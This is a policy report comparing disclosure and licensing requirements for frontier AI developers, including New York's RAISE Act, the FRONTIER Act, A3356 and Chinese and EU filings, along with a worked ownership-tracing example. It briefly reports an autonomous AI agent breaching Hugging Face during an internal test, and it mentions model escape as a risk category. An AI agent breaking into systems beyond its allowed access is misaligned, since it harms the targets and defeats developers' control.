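# Disclosure requirements in licence applications for frontier AI developers

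## Licensing, registration and the proposals to license frontier AI

A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. A regulator can grant or refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Banks, airlines, power stations and drug manufacturers operate under some form of licence. A licence application consists largely of compulsory disclosures, such as who owns the applicant, what else those owners run, whether any other authority has rejected the applicant, and how it will operate safely.

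Frontier AI developers are the newest candidates for licensing. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators usually set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, most often 10^26 arithmetic operations. An organisation that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States requires frontier developers to hold a licence. Several members of Congress want such a requirement, and New York will require a related filing, a disclosure statement, from 1 January 2027.

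### Can the regulator say no?

Statutes use the words licence, permit, registration and notification loosely, so the surest way to classify a scheme is to check whether the regulator can refuse permission, and on what grounds.

A regulator can refuse a licence, and the grounds usually include a judgement about the applicant, for example that its directors are dishonest or that it lacks the competence to do the work safely. Lawyers call the standard behind that judgement a fitness test. A permit, in ordinary usage, is a licence for a single act, place or object. The regulator can refuse a permit too, but its reasons mostly concern the object rather than the applicant. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, notes that anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft in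 the United States needs a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions.

Registration is a filing that an organisation must make before it acts and that the regulator has no general discretion to refuse. Officials can return an incomplete form, but they cannot reject a registrant merely because they distrust it. Food facilities that serve the US market register with the Food and Drug Administration in this way, giving a name, an address, food categories and contact details, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Notification is weaker still. The organisation tells the regulator what it is doing and carries on, and a regulator that objects needs some other power to intervene.

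A scheme's name can mislead, whether it is called registration or licensing. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins "register", but the program is a licensing scheme in most respects that matter, because inspectors verify what the laboratories disclose and officials run background checks on key individuals to keep the material from the wrong people. Some regimes use both registration and licensing. The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires suppliers to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and requires special authorisation for the substances of highest concern.

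### From filing to revocation

An applicant first submits the forms, supporting documents and usually a fee. Staff then check that the file is complete, without checking whether the answers are true. In many regimes, the period for a decision starts only when staff accept the file, so an applicant that leaves gaps mostly delays its own application.

During the investigation, staff check the applicant's answers against company registers, court records and other regulators' files. They ask further questions, and may interview key persons (the directors, officers and others whose own record counts) or visit the premises. The depth of these investigations varies enormously between industries, and much of the difference between a strict regime and a lax one comes from this rather than from the wording of the form.

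A regulator with doubts about an application can grant the licence with conditions, such as a cap on the scale of the activity or a duty to report accidents. If it refuses, it normally has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge before a court or tribunal. The refusal also becomes an adverse action, an official decision that other regulators will ask about on their own forms.

The holder of a fixed-term licence must update its answers at renewal. Between renewals, it usually has to report material changes, such as a new owner. Anderljung and colleagues describe licence revocation as a widely available tool in finance, where EU supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorisation under certain conditions. Revocation has force because the bank cannot lawfully operate without authorisation. A regulator that only receives notifications has no comparable permission to withdraw.

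### What the disclosures are for

Disclosure does three jobs in this process, and a register can do two of them without any power to refuse.

Screening is the one use of disclosure that requires the power to refuse an application. A regulator screens applicants by reading their records to keep out those who would probably do harm. If it must accept every complete filing, it can at most use a damning answer to decide whom to watch.

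Disclosure also ties the licence to specific people and companies. Owners can dissolve a company, rename it or sell it, and a regulator that knows only the name on the licence may find nobody to hold responsible when something goes wrong. McKernon and colleagues point out that even an ordinary corporate registration names an agent to accept the legal papers that start a lawsuit or an enforcement action.

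Finally, disclosure puts a developer's claims on record, so the regulator can hold the developer to them later. Suppose a developer states that only forty named employees can access the machines that store its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If an intruder copies the weights and the regulator finds that four hundred people had access, it can show that the statement was false without having to argue about what security would have been reasonable. Where the law also punishes false answers, it may be easier to prove that the developer made a false statement than that it was negligent.

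### Training, internal use and deployment

An AI licensing law has to specify which activity needs a licence. Training is the computation that produces the model. Internal use is what the developer's own staff and software do with the model before or without release. Deployment gives outsiders access to it. The boundary between internal use and deployment depends on how the law is drafted. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, counted anyone who took steps to start a training run as a developer, but defined "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Under such a definition, a company could use a model in-house for years without deploying it.

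In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a licence for development to complement one for deployment. They noted that thieves can steal a model before its release, that companies test models on crowdworkers and use them internally, and that some models may never be meant for the public.

Events in 2026 have strengthened their case. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill would cover systems a company offers to third parties and exclude incidents in structured testing, but the breach began in an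 internal test with an unreleased model. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would extend large developers' reports of catastrophic risk to internal use, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

The earlier a licence is required, the more the application has to rely on information about the developer rather than the model. A developer applying before deployment can submit test results from the finished model. Before training, nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do, so the regulator can examine only the developer's security, plans, people and past conduct.

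### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the idea its fullest early statement in 2023. They argued that a licence lets the government check compliance before an activity begins, whereas a supervisor can fine a developer only after it has broken safety rules. A deployment licence would go to developers who showed that they met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate,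 and warned that applying it to the models of the time could impose excessive burdens. They also worried that regulators might lack the expertise to judge what companies told them, and that the rules might entrench incumbents.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Developers would have had to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The 2024 Senate bill on "American dominance" proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Department of Commerce, but Congress enacted neither the framework nor the bill.

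In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues instead proposed national registries of frontier models that deliberately excluded licensing requirements and mandatory standards. They argue that governments know less about AI than about any other industry of comparable importance, and need to know more before they can write good rules. A registry would provide that knowledge with little extra work, because developers would mostly report information they already have, and later legislation could build on it. Developers would register each qualifying model before public deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

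Governments could still enforce the scheme by fining a developer a percentage of its annual turnover. Businesses that use frontier models would also have to check that the models were on the register, so an unregistered model would lose its customers.

Registration is a serious alternative to licensing, particularly for a government that doubts its own ability to judge an application. McKernon and colleagues' summary lists eleven kinds of information for a register, including training compute, data, architecture, security and test results. Only one, "basic information on the developing organization", concerns the developer. Officials would learn a good deal about a model from such a register but rather little about its developer, and a developer with a terrible record could register by completing the form.

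In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. They mainly criticize computing thresholds. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No research had shown that danger begins at that threshold, which was a rough proxy for the next generation of models. That same month, OpenAI released a first version of o1, which owed much of its ability to extra computation while answering. It also released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

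Training compute is also hard to measure. It is unclear whether to count the computation that produced synthetic training data, or a run that fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Different states could answer differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base regulation on something like a company's annual spending on AI research, which they estimate would cover five to ten American firms. They concede that rapid progress soon pushes the strongest models over any fixed threshold, though the law then also covers many models that are no longer at the frontier.

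The proposal to regulate companies rather than models is not itself a case for licensing, and it leaves open how demanding the rules should be. It matters for disclosure because a regulator of companies will want to know things about a developer that are not properties of any model, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. Someone must also decide whether the regulated company is the laboratory, its parent or the partner that pays for the computers, a problem that a computing threshold avoids.

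Recent drafts mix the two approaches. Anthropic's draft federal bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), builds on a framework that covers a developer only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

### Congress in December 2026

The November elections changed who will write any federal law. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, having won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll that the law firm Crowell & Moring cites in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in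 their vote for Congress.

Licensing is under consideration again. Sen. Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models. They compare it with a revised FRONTIER Act and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but according to the paper, only MONITOR would require government approval before release. SAFE comes close, since it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal and external deployment, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

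Anthropic's draft is near the other end of the range. It would require the government to make its case, whereas a licence puts that burden on the applicant. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

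Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed the most literal form of company licence, modelled on the oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and all would have to seek reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. The proposal is still a framework without bill text, and it leaves unresolved a difficulty of regulating companies, which is how to define "AI company".

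None of these proposals is close to enactment. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus on the core of a bill or on whether federal rules should displace state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

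President Trump prefers the voluntary accord that he and AI executives signed in September, and his June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless calls his administration's handling of new models a de facto licensing regime. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats have neither on their own, so a federal licence would need support from many Republicans or a change of mind in the White House. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, now that Democrats have taken full control of six more of them.

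## What current AI laws and bills make developers file

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to file a disclosure statement about themselves. The FRONTIER Act would add nearly the same requirement to federal law. New York's Assembly Bill A3356, which has not been enacted, would create an actual licence, with a sworn application that the state could reject.

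### New York's disclosure statement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical. However, California's law has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement.

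The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the duty to file on a "large frontier developer". The developer must meet the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, which here includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and applies as soon as a training run begins. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are businesses that control the developer, are under its control, or share a controller with it. The act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

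Under a revenue test, a start-up with no sales could raise $5 billion from investors and spend all of it on training without having to file, unless an affiliate's sales put the group's revenue above the threshold.

New York's filing duty is in § 1428 of its General Business Law (current text in New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the list includes "develop", the duty covers training and internal use as well as release. The law gives no grace period, so on a literal reading, a group with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a qualifying training run and is in breach if it has not filed by then.

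The statement begins with the developer's identity, all the names under which it does business, its principal address and the address of every office in New York State. The wording is in the present tense, so a company that changed its name last year could apparently leave out the old one. The address requirement covers only offices, so a developer would not have to say where its data centres are.

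The ownership clause requires a developer to list its beneficial owners, meaning whoever ultimately enjoys or controls an interest in it, whatever name is on the share register. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only current beneficial owners of 50% or more.

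A private developer that lists on a stock exchange would no longer have to name every substantial holder, past and present, but only a majority owner if it has one. Few listed companies do, so most would have nobody to report. This is partly excusable because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company to identify themselves publicly.

A laboratory inside a listed group seems to fall under both rules. Google DeepMind, for example, is not publicly traded, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is. Under the 50% rule it would name only its parent, but under the 5% rule it might also have to name Alphabet's larger shareholders, depending on how the regulator counts indirect interests. The sentence on past holders refers to interests in "such owner or its predecessors", but the section has not mentioned an owner before. The drafters presumably meant the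 developer.

Finally, the developer names three contacts, the first of whom must answer government inquiries. These are the only people every filer has to identify, and they need not be directors or officers.

A statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if anything material in it changes or if ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else. A sale of the developer's shares does not change the model's legal owner, so it would require a new filing only if it counted as a material change, for instance because a buyer had crossed the 5% threshold.

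The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, and it divides its running costs among them. Section 1428 gives it no power to reject a statement because of its contents, so a developer whose named owner has fraud convictions could still be listed. New York has therefore created a registration scheme, although the section opens with the kind of prohibition that would suit a licence.

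DIGIT can lengthen the form. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the statutory items are a minimum. Under § 1429, the office can also adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. Without new legislation, New York could arguably ask about licences that other authorities have refused or revoked. A developer might reply that the statement is about identity and ownership, and that a general power to prescribe a form does not let the office demand the developer's whole disciplinary history.

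Developers provide all safety information separately from the disclosure statement, in a published safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of critical incidents. The transparency report covers a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A developer that fails to publish its framework faces a penalty, but the only conditions of operating are filing the disclosure statement and making the accompanying payment.

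### When New York's filing duty begins

The timetable caused some confusion in the autumn. After Hochul announced the state's plans on 21 September, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (Infobae, 2026) reported that registration would become mandatory in November and the other duties would follow in January. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from the local radio station WRFA, also gave November in its opening line, but its list of duties gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for disclosure statements.

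DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Coverage since then, including Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), gives 1 January as the filing deadline. This fits the statute, because § 1428 has no legal force before 1 January and a developer can wait through December without breaking the law. But a developer cannot lawfully operate a frontier model in the state on 1 January without a statement, so in practice it has to file before the duty takes effect.

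The Department of Financial Services has issued some guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal-use risk. No account of the portal's launch describes a regulation that adds questions to the disclosure statement. One reason may be that the rule-making power in § 1429 takes effect on the same day as the rest of the article. Unlike A3356, the RAISE amendment has no clause authorising rules before that date.

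A developer filing under § 1428 identifies itself and its owners. The statutory list does not require it to declare compliance with anything, so Infobae overstated what the filing is when it called it a declaration of compliance in September.

New York may bring enforcement action against a developer that does not register, but a spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed deputy director for the act in September, and that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

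### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the named sponsor of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a print dated 22 July 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Hashim and colleagues already discuss a revised version. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a member would have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed by then. The July wording is therefore evidence of what its drafters wanted, but developers may not have to follow it.

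Section 4(k) of that print closely follows New York's section. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement filed with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would contain the same names, addresses, owners and contacts, with the same 5% and 50% thresholds and five-year look-back. The addresses would cover every office in the United States. The drafters corrected the sentence on past owners to refer clearly to interests in the developer or its predecessor, but they kept the overlap that covers a private laboratory with a listed parent.

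The deadlines are more lenient at the start and stricter afterwards. A developer would have to file its first statement within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever came later. It would then have to renew the statement every year, and by the date of a material change or a transfer of the model. New York's section requires renewal "whenever" such a change occurs but sets no date.

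The bill also defines large developers differently. Over the preceding 36 months, the developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover the heavily funded start-up that falls outside New York's definition, provided it met the revenue threshold. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate is oddly narrow. It refers only to control through an intermediary, so read literally, it would exclude direct subsidiaries.

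A federal regulator would have less freedom than DIGIT to add questions. The Under Secretary could prescribe the form and manner of the statement, but section 4(k) has no equivalent of New York's phrase about all the information the office requires. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the bill's rule-making authority as narrow. It also says the July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the RAISE Act as one of its targets. If that version had passed, Congress might have fixed a short list of questions while making it harder for New York to write a longer one. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

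The same bill would require auditors, not developers, to apply for a licence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would have to hire one of these auditors, a private body called an independent verification organisation, to assess whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The Under Secretary would issue the licences, and section 3(c) sets out what the licensing rules must cover.

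An applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it, and how it would update its methods as the technology changed. It would name its subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of its staff and theirs. The rules would also have to require verifiers to report their funding and revenue sources, and to audit their personnel and leadership for ties to the AI industry.

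The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant had shown its independence and that every element of its plan was adequate. The licence could be revoked for a misleading plan or for a material change that compromised the verifier's independence.

A developer's disclosure statement would give only its owners and three contacts, while the company that checks its work would have to account for its money, methods and staff. The difference is partly justified, because a verifier is useful only if it is competent and independent. Once hired, it would also have access to the developer's unredacted records, personnel and systems, so the government would learn a good deal about the developer through its reports. But only the very largest developers would need a verifier, and it would assess safety frameworks and risk controls. Nobody would be responsible for looking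 into the owners' past. Even the verifier's application includes no express question about earlier refusals or revocations.

### A3356, a licence application under oath

Assembly Bill A3356, the New York State Legislature's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*, would let New York's secretary of state issue, refuse, suspend and revoke licences. It covers "high-risk" AI systems and sets no computing threshold. Its examples include critical infrastructure, credit scoring, targeted advertising, police work and autonomous weapons. A system can qualify whether it does these things directly or indirectly, and even "without purpose". This loose wording would probably cover most general-purpose models and many modest products.

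The applicant is the operator, meaning whoever distributes the system and controls its development. For publicly accessible code, the operator is the platform that hosts it, so a site such as Hugging Face might have to make sworn statements about the uses of models that other people built. A company would also need a supplemental licence for each additional high-risk system it developed.

For most systems the bill requires a licence before operation but not before development. The exception is autonomous weapons, where the developer would have to tell the secretary in writing, before active development began, what the system was for and how it would limit the risks. The developer would also have to give the names and addresses of "all persons involved" in developing the system. For a large engineering project, that might be several hundred people, most of them with no say in how the weapon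 would be used. The secretary could then order the work to stop.

Section 513 requires the ordinary application to be in writing and under oath. It must give the applicant's exact name and address and, for a corporation, the date and place of incorporation. It must also list the business and home addresses of every principal, every officer and every member of the applicant's ethics and risk management board, which must have at least five members, none of them officers or directors of the company. The applicant must describe all known general uses of the system, including those it foresees introducing itself. The bill defines a use case as a "broad category of potential use", so an applicant could perhaps meet this last requirement with a short list of categories.

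Section 506 covers owners, whom § 513 does not mention. It orders the Department of State to write application rules that ensure the disclosure of "all material owners and interest holders". The bill does not define "material" or set a percentage. The rules must also ensure that officials who control an application have no interest in it, a safeguard that neither of the disclosure statements has.

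The secretary could refuse an applicant on grounds of character and general fitness, yet the application contains almost nothing that would help the secretary judge either. It includes no employment history, criminal record or list of earlier licences. The secretary would have to add such questions to the prescribed form or investigate. Section 526 would let the secretary examine people under oath and demand books, source code and logs, but it is framed around violations and licensees' conduct rather than the vetting of new applicants.

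Most of the information would arrive after the licence was granted. A licensee would report malfunctions that had harmed someone or could have. Its system would generate a log every time it operated, and the licensee would keep the logs for ten years and back up every version of the system. It would file an annual business report under penalty of perjury, and its ethics board would report separately on uses, risks and incidents. Outside software that connected to the licensed system would need a certificate of compliance with cybersecurity standards, and the licensee would need controls that could shut the system down. The secretary could add requirements case by case for systems that endanger state or national security.

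Parts of the bill fit modern AI poorly. A licensee would need written consent before modifying or upgrading its source code, and would have to explain the purpose, the new functions and the new risks. But further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal by altering its weights, and may leave the source code as it was. A regulator applying these definitions strictly could therefore have to approve a small interface change, such as a new menu, but not review a new model.

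### The three filings compared

| | New York § 1428 | FRONTIER Act § 4(k), July 2026 print | New York A3356 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Bill, since revised | Bill |
| Who files | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with group revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Operators of high-risk AI systems |
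| When | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | One year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later | Before operating; earlier for autonomous weapons |
| Owners | 5% now or in the past five years if private; 50% if public | Same thresholds | All material owners, under rules still to be written |
| Affiliates | Count towards revenue; no list | Count towards revenue and spending; no list | No list |
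| Key people | Three contacts | Three contacts | Principals, officers and ethics board members |
| Prior adverse actions | None | None | None |
| Use cases | None in the statement | None in the statement | All known general uses |
| Renewal | Every two years, on material change or on transfer of the model | Every year, on material change or on transfer of the model | No fixed term; supplemental licence for each new system |
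| Publication | List of filers, without contact details | List of filers, without contact details | Directory of licensees' names and locations |
| Power to refuse | No | No | Yes |

The work of compiling a list of affiliates is a weak reason to leave it out of the two disclosure statements. A developer near the threshold already has to identify its affiliates and add up their revenue to learn whether it must file. The regulator receives the names of the people above the developer, but not of the other companies those people control.

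None of the three lists requires an applicant to report a licence that another authority has denied or revoked. This may not matter much for the first filers, because the United States has no frontier AI licences to revoke yet and the press follows the largest developers closely. The omission will matter more as less familiar companies cross the thresholds, or when an owner has a bad record in another licensed industry.

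Under § 508 of A3356, the department would send its final findings of a violation to any other state agency that had licensed the same business. The bill would thus warn other regulators about AI companies, but it would not require those companies to disclose what other regulators had found. Under § 510, the secretary could also bar people who had helped to build an unregistered system from obtaining licences in future. Enforcing that bar would require recognising those people when they were involved in a new company, but § 513 reveals only the principals, officers and board members.

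The five-year record of past owners in the two disclosure statements is the only item in any of the statutory lists that covers the past. Suppose a developer gets into serious trouble, sells its models to a new company and dissolves. If the new company counts as its successor, the old owners' names should appear in the filing, but officials would have to know already why those names mattered.

### Filings in China and the European Union

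The Chinese and European regimes concentrate instead on the model. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services open to the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The filing procedure, formally a registration, comes from rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment. If the file is complete, the authorities have thirty working days to record it and issue a number.

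The Cyberspace Administration of China has a more demanding procedure for large language models before launch. Providers submit a security assessment with details of their training data, lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions, and officials test the model themselves. A provider that fails cannot offer its service to the public, so the filing works much like a licence. It focuses heavily on what the model might produce, above all politically sensitive content. The administration publishes which services have passed.

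The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The notification contains evidence that the model qualifies. The provider can also argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission does not license models, but it can later require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

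The technical documentation covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it must also cover evaluations and adversarial testing. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, but under Article 53 they must submit it only when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, requests it. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, which gives officials a point of contact, much as New York's three contacts do. Neither the notification nor the required documentation covers who owns the provider.

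## Owners and controllers

Whoever controls a company can dismiss its managers and change its plans. A regulator that trusts an applicant's managers therefore also wants to know who could replace them. Casino regulators worry mostly about criminal money, broadcasting regulators about one owner controlling too many stations, and nuclear regulators about foreign governments. The owners of a frontier developer might press it to release a model before testing is complete, or obtain its model weights for another company or a foreign state.

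Which owners a developer must disclose depends on how the application question is worded. The drafter has to decide how large a stake counts, whether to measure it in equity or votes, whether to look behind holding companies, and whether to combine the stakes of holders who act together. The drafter also has to decide how to treat people who could buy shares later or have just sold them.

### Halden AI

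Suppose Halden AI is a private company that trains frontier models. Its largest shareholder, Halden Holdings, has 40% of the equity but 60% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. A foreign state's investment fund owns 60% of Halden Holdings. Fund A has 12% of Halden AI and Fund C has 4.8%, and the same firm manages both. A chipmaker has 4%, plus warrants (rights to buy new shares at a set price) that would take it to 6%. Employees and other small investors own the remaining 39.2% of Halden AI, and small investors own the rest of Halden Holdings.

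If applicants must name only direct holders of 5% or more of the equity, Halden AI lists Halden Holdings and Fund A, and the regulator learns nothing about the foreign state, the link between the funds or the chipmaker.

Tracing ownership through Halden Holdings adds the state fund to the owners of Halden AI. The fund owns 60% of Halden Holdings, which owns 40% of Halden AI, so its indirect share is 0.6 × 40% = 24%. Any other investor would need 12.5% of Halden Holdings to hold 5% of Halden AI indirectly.

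Multiplying the fund's 60% of Halden Holdings by that company's 60% of Halden AI gives the fund's economic share, 36%, but understates its voting power. The fund can choose Halden Holdings' directors and so decide how Halden Holdings casts all its votes in Halden AI. The fund therefore controls Halden AI, even though 36% looks like a large minority stake.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, deals with this in its ownership rules. Companies use a "multiplier" to compute indirect holdings on the FCC's Form 323 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2009). The rules leave any link above 50% out of the multiplication, so the state fund would count as holding Halden Holdings' entire stake. The FCC also requires a separate form for each entity in the chain that holds a reportable interest. This adds paperwork but lets officials compare what the companies at each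 level say about one another.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the chain of reports ends at an owner whose partnership or company agreement insulates it from control, or whose stake in a corporate licensee is below 5%. That makes sense for a passive investor in a radio station, but it would be riskier for a frontier developer, because an investor with no say in management might still have a contract that gives it early access to models.

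Adding linked holders' stakes together puts the manager of Funds A and C on the form, with 16.8%. Without this step, a manager could run four funds with 4.9% each and keep a combined 19.6% off the form. Broadcasting rules have required licensees to add up interests that they know one person ultimately holds through custodial accounts or holding companies. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a company may not know that the same person controls two of its shareholders.

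The chipmaker would have to be disclosed if its warrants were counted. If Halden AI has 100 million shares, the chipmaker owns 4 million and would need about 2.13 million newly issued shares to reach 6% of the new total. Federal securities rules count shares that a holder has the right to acquire within 60 days. But warrants that a supplier can exercise only after delivering a certain number of chips might stay outside that window for years, while both companies plan around them. It would be better to require licence applicants to disclose all warrants and state when each becomes exercisable.

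| Holder | Share of equity | Share of votes | Listed under a bare 5% equity rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Holdings | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| State fund | 24%, indirectly | Controls Halden Holdings' 60% | Only with look-through |
| Fund A | 12% | 8% | Yes |
| Manager of Funds A and C | 16.8% | 11.2% | Only with aggregation |
| Chipmaker | 4%, or 6% with warrants | 2.7%, or 4% with warrants | Only if warrants count |
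| Small holders | 39.2% | 26.1% | No |

The same shareholdings therefore produce two names or five, depending on how ownership is defined. New York's § 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the phrase "beneficially own" but does not define it. The word "beneficially" suggests that a developer must identify the owners behind a holding company, but the section does not address common managers or warrants. The state's AI office, DIGIT, could settle this by defining the phrase. Without a definition, careful lawyers for two similar developers could file quite different lists.

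### Votes and equity

The figures for Halden AI also show why a regulator should ask about votes and equity separately. Each Halden Holdings share carries 2.25 times as many votes as an ordinary share, so if the regulator asked only about equity, Halden Holdings would look like a 40% investor that the others could outvote. Asking only about votes would leave out the chipmaker, which would have about 4% even after using its warrants.

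Amendments from the Nevada Gaming Commission (2011) required a licence for anyone with more than 5% of a private casino company's equity or more than 5% of its voting securities.

If Halden AI listed on a stock exchange and its main shareholders kept the same proportions, New York's 50% threshold would apply. If "interest" in that threshold means equity, Halden AI would report nobody, and the state fund would no longer appear in its next disclosure statement even though it still controlled the company. If "interest" includes votes, Halden AI would have to report Halden Holdings, and should also report the fund behind it.

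Meta has a structure like this. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes but well under a fifth of its equity, so whether Meta would have to list him in New York depends on the same undefined word.

### How other regulators set the threshold

Bank regulators concentrate on buyers who could take control. Under the federal Change in Bank Control Act, a buyer must give notice before acquiring 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares, and the regulator can object. Regulators also presume control at 10% if the bank's shares are publicly registered or nobody else holds a larger block. The timing matters as much as the percentage, because a bank regulator can stop a purchase before it happens, whereas New York would learn of a new owner from a renewed disclosure statement.

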